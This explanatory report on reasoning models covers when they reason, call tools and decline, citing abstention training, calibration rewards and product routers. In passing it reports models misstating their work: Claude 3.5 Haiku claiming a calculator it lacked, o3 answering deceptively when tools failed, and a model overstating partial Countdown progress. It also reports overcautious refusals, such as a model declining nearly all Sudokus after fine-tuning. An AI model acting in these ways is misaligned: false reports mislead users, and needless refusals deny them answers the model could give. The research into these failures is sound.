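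| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 1.6 points compared with training only for right answers. Much of its calibration carried over to science and trivia questions. But on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the models got right only about 5% of the time, the calibration error was still 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one.

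The middle row matters most for deciding when to reason, because only confidence stated beforehand can inform that decision. The 30-billion-weight model trained this way had almost perfectly calibrated confidence, but it was nearly the same for every problem, so it barely distinguished those the model would solve from those it wouldn't. CALIBER may produce better confidence estimates beforehand, but the main results evaluate only the later ones.

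Even a perfect forecast of this kind would estimate only p1, the chance of success with reasoning. That chance can be 99% for 2 + 2 and 90% for a hundred swaps, although only the swaps need reasoning. To weigh the trade-off, the model would also have to forecast its chance of success without reasoning. CALIBER reasons on every question, so it saves no tokens.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do

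OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based its choice on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It learned from how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Users' switches and preferences are weak evidence about confident mistakes, because users who don't notice an error have no reason to switch.

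According to The Decoder, users soon complained that the router was opaque and didn't always choose the most capable version. But it increased the use of reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from less than 1% to 7%, according to dev.ua, which cites WIRED. OpenAI still removed automatic switching in December 2025 for free users and those on its cheapest plan. The Decoder points out that reasoning models can take minutes to answer and that most people don't want to wait.

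Since then, OpenAI has given users more control:

- In March 2026, automatic switching became a setting for paying users, as Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) records.
- In August, one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took over both instant replies and deeper reasoning for subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a slider with which they set the amount of reasoning, and a "Think" button for free users.
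- In October, GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT with levels from Instant to Extra High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* add that it can begin to answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and then add what it finds.

A slider helps people who know which questions are hard for a model. Someone who doesn't know that counting is hard for a model may well leave the slider on Instant when asking how many times a word occurs in a page of text.

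Anthropic leaves more of the choice to the model. Its *Steering thinking* explains that Claude decides whether to think, and for how long, based on the complexity of each request. Developers can influence this with five effort levels. At "high", the default, Claude almost always thinks. At "medium" it may skip thinking on simple questions, and at "low" it does so to save time. Instructions in the prompt also change how often it thinks, though their effect can depend on the exact wording. Anthropic warns that less thinking may lower the quality of answers and advises developers to measure this on their own tasks.

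Google says Gemini models also adjust their reasoning to the complexity of a request by default. Developers can set a level from "minimal" to "high", but "minimal" doesn't guarantee that the model won't think, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro they can't turn thinking off. Google's examples of tasks that need no thinking include saying where DeepMind was founded and checking whether an email asks for a meeting. Its examples of hard tasks include solving an AIME problem and writing a complete web application.

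These documents describe what the models respond to but not how the decision works inside them, and none seems to report how often a model answers immediately when it should have reasoned first. Developers could estimate this by rerunning the questions on which a model skipped reasoning, this time with reasoning forced, and measuring the share of answers that change from wrong to right. At default settings, Claude probably makes few errors of this kind, simply because it seldom skips reasoning.

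### When to run a program instead

For some problems, a chain of thought is also the wrong choice. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 10,000 single-digit products. At five tokens each, that is 50,000 tokens, and even if each step were right 99.99% of the time, the whole calculation would be error-free only about 37% of the time. The model could instead write a one-line program, which requires copying only 200 digits correctly.

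Writing code doesn't always save tokens. A model can follow a ball through a hundred swaps by writing a hundred positions, but to have a program do it, the model may have to copy out all hundred swaps. A program has a clear advantage when the work grows much faster than the input, as in long multiplication or listing every string of 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet. It also has a clear advantage in counting if it can read the input directly rather than through the model's copy.

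The rule for calling a tool is the same as for reasoning, except that it counts the resources and time the call uses instead of the tokens. A model can make the mistake of running a program to add 2 and 3, which wastes a little time, or of writing down a 200-digit product without calculating it, which is usually worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no calculator but claimed to have used one, which hides the second kind of mistake from the reader.

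AdaptThink's training could in principle also teach a model when to call a tool. Half of the attempts at each problem would have to use the tool and half would have to do without it, with a small bonus for doing without. The result would depend on the training problems. If they all involved multiplying numbers short enough to handle in one pass, the model would learn never to use the tool.

Developers publish even less about how models decide to use tools than about how they decide to think. OpenAI's router considered whether tools were needed when it chose a model. Claude's effort level controls both thinking and tool use. Anthropic says that at higher effort, Claude thinks longer, makes more tool calls and checks more of its work. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that at lower effort, Claude reads fewer files and tends to ask the user for context rather than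 use tokens to find it. Someone who lowers the effort to avoid long deliberation may therefore also get fewer calculations and checks.

A model that calls a tool must also notice when the call fails. When OpenAI disabled browsing tools or made them return errors, its graders classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for GPT-5's reasoning model. Earlier models sometimes invented the information the tool should have supplied.

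### Computation or appearance?

The trained models reason more on harder tests, but those tests are also written in a different style. GSM8K consists of short stories about shopping and travel, while AIME problems read like advanced mathematics. A rule that skipped reasoning on the stories and used it on AIME, based only on style, would behave almost exactly like the larger AdaptThink model. That model also reasoned more on the harder levels within MATH, which is better evidence that it responds to difficulty. But Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict fairly well from the words alone how hard students find competition problems, so the model may still be responding to wording.

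In the examples Fang and colleagues give, their model was almost certain to skip long reasoning on straightforward calculations and to use it on problems with several conditions and concepts. That is sensible for school mathematics, but a long nested expression is also a straightforward calculation, and it can need far more dependent steps than a problem with three unfamiliar concepts. Another awkward case, from Google's guide, is the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. The question is about as short as the one about the email, but unless the model has memorized the answer (5,117), it has to find and add 50 numbers.

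Some of the evidence suggests that training takes the model's own abilities into account. On AIME, long reasoning raised accuracy by 29 points for the original 7-billion-weight model and by 15 for the smaller one. After training, the larger model used long reasoning on 94% of the problems and the smaller one on 60%. A rule based only on how hard the problems look would have produced the same rate for both. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers stopped training the two models at different points.

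The best test of transfer, however, suggests that the models reacted to the same features of the questions rather than judging their own chances of answering correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained both models only on mathematics, then gave them MMLU, a set of 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Replies became 32% to 39% shorter and accuracy did not fall. But each model skipped its reasoning on 16.4% of the questions, even though one got 64% right and the other 42%. If each were judging its own chances, the same rate would be a coincidence. The test also provides little evidence about long computations, because many MMLU questions mainly require knowledge.

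Neither study lengthened a computation while keeping its wording the same. Researchers could do this simply by moving brackets. The expressions (8 − 3) × (7 − 5) and ((8 − 3) × 7) − 5 contain the same numbers, signs and number of brackets, but the first takes two rounds of operations and the second takes three. With eight numbers, the difference can be three rounds against seven. Researchers could first measure how much reasoning improves a model's accuracy on each kind of expression, and then let the model choose whether to reason. If it chooses according to how much computation a problem needs, it should reason more often on the deeply nested expressions, and the difference should be largest where reasoning helps most.

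Such a model should first learn to choose on other material, such as word problems, because otherwise it could simply learn that a row of opening brackets marks a hard problem. Lists of cup swaps would then test whether the choice transfers, since a model that reasons only when a question looks difficult would answer the hundred-swap list without reasoning first.

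## Can models learn to decline when extra reasoning will not be enough?

If a model has to follow a ball through a million swaps and can't run a program, it will run out of tokens before it finishes. It should decline, or give the part of the answer it has worked out. Whether it learns to do so depends largely on how its training scores a wrong answer compared with no answer.

### A score that makes declining pay

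Ordinary right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, because a wrong answer costs nothing. A simple alternative gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 9 when it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues' proposal for tests is the same rule, except that they start from the threshold and work out the penalty.

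A blind guess among five cups is right 20% of the time, so it scores −0.6 on average with λ = 1 and −7 with λ = 9. If a model writes out a hundred swaps and is right 90% of the time, it scores 0.8 on average with λ = 1 and 0 with λ = 9, the same as if it had declined.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and never declines averages −9.1 points per question, while one that declines everything gets 0.

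### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty in training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from what they say about one another. Each puzzle had five to seven inhabitants, and about a third of the puzzles were logically complex. The model could reason for up to 4,096 tokens before giving a solution or replying "I don't know". They trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty.

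| Penalty λ | Accuracy on puzzles it answered | Share declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | Almost none |
| 1 | 95% | About 20% |
| 2 | 97% | 15% to 30% |
| 10 | Above 99% | About a third |
| 20 | None answered | All |

The copy with a penalty of 10 declined more than 95% of the hard puzzles but only about 10% of the easy ones. A rule that declined every puzzle that looked hard would have produced almost the same results, so the 99% doesn't show that the model could distinguish its good solutions from its bad ones. The copy with a penalty of 1 declined about 60% of the hard puzzles, which may reflect finer judgment or a different standard for what counts as hard.

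High penalties also make training less stable. About 80 steps into training, the copy with a penalty of 10 was declining 97% of the easy puzzles, and it didn't start answering most of them again until about step 300. The copy with a penalty of 20 ended up declining everything. It probably stayed that way because a model that never answers can't earn points for being right.

A declined puzzle can go to another model or back to the same one. Mohamadi and colleagues started with the copy trained with a penalty of 10 and passed each declined puzzle to the copy with the next lower penalty, down to the one trained without a penalty. This solved 88.1% of the puzzles in 2.2 attempts on average. But the last copy almost always answers, so hardly any puzzles remained declined and 11.5% of the final answers were wrong. They also re-asked the copy with a penalty of 1 whenever it declined, up to 64 attempts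 in all. Its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its share of wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. A developer who cares more about errors than coverage should stop earlier and hand the remaining puzzles to a person.

### Learning from failed attempts

Reinforcement learning can't reward a reply that the model never tries. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. The models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never declined unless the prompt encouraged it. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with λ = 1, it still declined almost none of the puzzles it failed to solve.

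To address this, they turned failures into examples of declining. Whenever the model gave a wrong answer during training, they kept its reasoning and replaced the answer with an apology and a short summary of how far it had got. The original attempt scored −1 and the rewritten one 0, so training favoured declining at the point where the model had gone wrong.

Before this training, Qwen3-8B solved 60% of the Countdown puzzles, declined 14% and failed on the other 26%. Afterwards it solved 61%, declined 37% and failed on about 2%. The training also helped on Sudoku, which the model had not practised. It went from failing on about 42% of Sudokus to 17%, and the share it solved hardly changed. But the larger Qwen3-14B solved fewer Sudokus after the training, down from 51% to 45%.

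These puzzles are among the best tests of whether a model declines when it lacks the computation to solve a problem, since they require no outside knowledge. Their solutions are also easy to check. A model can evaluate its Countdown expression to see whether it equals the target, and it can compare a Knights and Knaves solution with every statement. But after tracking a ball through a long list of swaps, it can check its answer only by doing the work again. Models may therefore be worse at declining other long computations than their results on these puzzles suggest.

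### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model could also state its chance of being right and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to give a confidence q after its reasoning and answer. The reward was c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which is lowest on average when q matches the true chance of being right.

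If that chance is p and the model reports it honestly, the average reward is p². A guess among five cups earns an average of 0.04 when stated with 20% confidence, but about −0.45 when stated with 90% confidence. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by giving its best answer. Some other scoring rules don't have this property. With a logarithmic penalty for inaccurate confidence, the honest guess would earn about −0.30, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns 0.

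The table compares this reward with ordinary training for right answers.

| Training questions | Accuracy, ordinary → new reward | Calibration error, same kind of question | Calibration error, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several passages) | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |

An average gap of 21 to 25 percentage points is still large. Damani and colleagues also removed one or both of the relevant passages from many of the HotpotQA questions, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when a passage was missing. In mathematics it had to judge its own working, and the AUROC of its confidence was only 0.67.

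Later studies change the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a term for the model's confidence in its reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier score with a signal based on entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are. The second study tested its signal on trivia and search-engine questions, which mostly depend on what a model knows.

In principle, one model with accurate confidence could handle any penalty λ by declining whenever its confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with theirs on the harder MATH problems. The two did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty, but the copies trained for a specific penalty scored higher when mistakes were penalized.

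### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Training a model only to give right answers can make it worse at declining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false claim, ask for an opinion as if it were a fact, or concern events after the model's training.

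Two models with extra training in reasoning declined these questions 24% less often on average than the versions without it. This happened even in mathematics and science, which reasoning models train on heavily. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally made models decline less often. Models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer. A detailed instruction to decline when appropriate helped but didn't solve the problem.

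Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs of such doubt in five open models. They gave the models unanswerable competition mathematics problems, such as ones that lacked a necessary fact or used an undefined operation ⊗. The prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise, they made up the missing facts or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

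Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circling attempts, the model answered "I don't know" at one of these points. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the question, but this is weaker evidence because the request stated that the question was unanswerable. Separately, most probes of the models' internal vectors distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time by the end of the reasoning.

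The researchers used these probes to detect when a model seemed to recognise the problem, then nudged it towards declining. Qwen3-14B's rate of correct refusals rose from 54% to 78%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1.5 percentage points. At least part of the failure is therefore that the model does not act on a signal it already has. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) links this gap between detecting and declining to a "hallucination tax" of reinforcement learning, in which rewards for long reasoning may suppress refusals.

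Newer models still often fail to decline when they should. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models from six families were worse at declining than both people and ordinary versions of the same models. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), Peng, Chen and colleagues inserted contradictions into AIME problems. Gemini 3 solved 95% of the original problems but recognised only 21% of the contradictory ones. GPT-5.1, at low reasoning effort, solved 62% and recognised 43%.

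### Declining on the basis of internal signals

Some methods decide whether to decline by reading the model's internal vectors, without changing its weights. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's vectors using a method similar to Cencerrado and colleagues', but they compared questions whose answer was in an accompanying passage with questions whose answer was missing from it. The system declines when a new question scores low along this direction.

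Using the direction, the researchers correctly judged whether the passage was sufficient 82.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% when they asked the model directly. Accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points on question sets from other sources. Two trained alternatives fell by 16 and 22 points, which made them less accurate on those sets than asking the model. But the researchers set the cut-off using the fact that exactly half of the test questions were unanswerable, and a developer doesn't know that proportion for real users' questions.

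The full system, called YOPO, answers or declines in a single forward pass. It includes a small network that adjusts the model's vectors to improve its answers, but this adjustment distorts the signal the system uses to decide whether to decline. A second small network therefore reverses the adjustment before the system reads the signal.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, tried a similar method on mathematics problems that had answers but were too hard for the model. Simple classifiers used the vector at the last token of the question to predict, before any reasoning, whether the model would succeed, and were right 97% to 99% of the time. When a classifier predicted failure, the researchers made the model start its reply with a statement that the question was beyond its ability, and then outline an approach. The models declined at least 97% of the problems they would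 have got wrong, and overall accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points.

These figures are surprisingly high, given that Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted success on mathematics much less well. The main test used only about 120 problems from four competitions of different difficulty, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise which competition a problem came from. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may partly reflect general difficulty.

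### Three reasons to decline

These studies cover three different reasons for declining, and each calls for a different next step.

| What is missing | Example | What would help | Where researchers test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A dose for a dog of unknown weight | Asking the user | Most of AbstentionBench, altered mathematics problems, passages without the answer |
| Knowledge | An obscure award winner | Looking it up | TriviaQA, SimpleQA, questions about recent events |
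| Computation | A ball after a million swaps | More steps or a program | Countdown, Sudoku, Knights and Knaves, hard mathematics |

These categories overlap somewhat. A model may fail a mathematics problem because it doesn't know a theorem it needs. Noticing that a question has no answer can also require more computation than the model has. A contradiction can take a lot of work to find, and to prove that a Countdown puzzle has no solution, a model may have to rule out every possible expression.

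Methods that detect missing information have no obvious way to detect too little computation. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, stop a model when its reasoning contains too many phrases like "impossible to determine" or "without the details". A list of a million swaps leaves out no details, so it gives the model no obvious reason to write such phrases. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, have a model reconstruct the question from its reasoning, and make it decline if the result differs from the original. This can reveal an invented fact, but a model that loses track of the ball at swap 60 is still reasoning about the right question.

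Studying missing knowledge doesn't seem to be a good substitute for studying problems that are too hard, either. The direction that Cencerrado and colleagues found for trivia was nearly useless on school word problems. A prompt helped the models in AbstentionBench decline, but when Zhang and colleagues adapted it to problems that were too hard, their models declined none of them.

There is some evidence of transfer in the other direction. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on Countdown, then tested it on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Based on their reported scores, it declined about 19% of the questions, and its failures fell from 40% to about 23%, while its share of right answers fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Some of these refusals may have replaced attempts that would have run out of tokens, so they don't necessarily show that the model recognised wrong answers.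 Even so, the model seems to have learned something from training on computation about when to stop on questions that also need knowledge.

The safest approach would be to train on all three reasons and give each its own reply. Peng and colleagues did this for two kinds of failure, with one label for contradictory problems and another for problems beyond the model's ability. When their training penalised false claims of a contradiction but included no contradictory problems, a small model's rate of detecting contradictions fell to 4.2%. When the training included such problems, Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 39% to 88%.

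### The cost of needless refusals

When a model declines a problem it would have solved, it loses a correct answer. Mohamadi and colleagues used different penalties to train another model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the harder MATH problems.

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 89% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and lost about one right answer per hundred questions. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 errors per hundred but lost about 25 more right answers, or seven for each error avoided. That is worthwhile if a mistake is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but few everyday questions are like that.

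Developers can't yet easily adjust how readily a model declines from one question to the next. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on all the penalties and stated the current one in the prompt, the share of questions it declined varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 among the separate copies.

How a model learns to decline also matters. Guan and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train an 8-billion-weight model on a fixed collection of correct solutions and refusals. The model did well on Countdown, but it declined 95% of the Sudokus and solved none, though it had solved 47% before this training. It had apparently learned to decline any unfamiliar problem.

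Peng and colleagues discourage needless refusals by comparing the model's success rate on each problem with a target. The reward for refusing is proportional to the target minus that rate. With a target of 60%, the reward is positive if the model succeeds in two of eight attempts and negative if it succeeds in seven. They raise the target during training, so the model becomes more cautious as it improves.

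Xie and colleagues instead set a limit on needless stops in advance. They record the peak density of phrases of doubt in each of the model's solutions to ordinary, answerable problems. With 99 such solutions and a limit of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th-lowest peak. The solution to a new answerable problem from the same mix then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the cut-off. There is no guarantee about how many bad questions the method will catch.

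### Useful partial answers

A model that answers only "I don't know" discards whatever it has worked out. For 299 × 89, it could answer that the product is about 27,000 and explain that it only rounded the numbers. That is more honest than calling 26,911 an estimate, because five exact digits suggest precision the model doesn't have. It could add that the product must be below 27,000, since it rounded both numbers up.

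A bound is especially useful when it is hard to prove that an answer is the best one. Suppose a model finds a 412-kilometre round trip through 60 cities. The shortest trip can't be longer than that. It also can't be shorter than half the sum of each city's distances to its two nearest neighbours, because it has to enter and leave every city. If this lower bound is 390 kilometres, the model can give 22 kilometres as the most by which its route could exceed the shortest one, without comparing all the routes.

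A rough estimate doesn't help with the ball under the cups, because being one cup off is as wrong as being three off. The model could describe the method, or write a short program and say that it hasn't run the code. It could also report the ball's position after the first 500 swaps, so someone else can continue from there. It would need to say how confident it is in that position, because even if each step is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of no mistake in 500 steps is only about 61%.

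Partial answers can mislead too. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, the model had to make 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. Its best attempt came to 89, yet it told the user it had nearly reached the target. It also reported that no valid expression had worked, which a reader could easily take to mean that none exists. However, (65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) equals 151. The model should have said that it had not found a solution.

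The scoring rules in these experiments do little to prevent this. Guan and colleagues' training gives a refusal 0 points whether or not its summary is accurate, and Mohamadi and colleagues accept only "I don't know". AbstentionBench counts a partial answer as declining, but doesn't measure how useful that answer is.

A grader could instead give a correct and useful partial answer a small score, v. If the model can always give one, it should attempt a full answer only when p exceeds (λ + v)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and v = 0.2, the threshold rises from 50% to 60%. If v is too high, the model will give partial answers to questions it could have answered fully. The grader would also have to check the partial answer, which is easy for a bound or a program but much harder for a description of a method.
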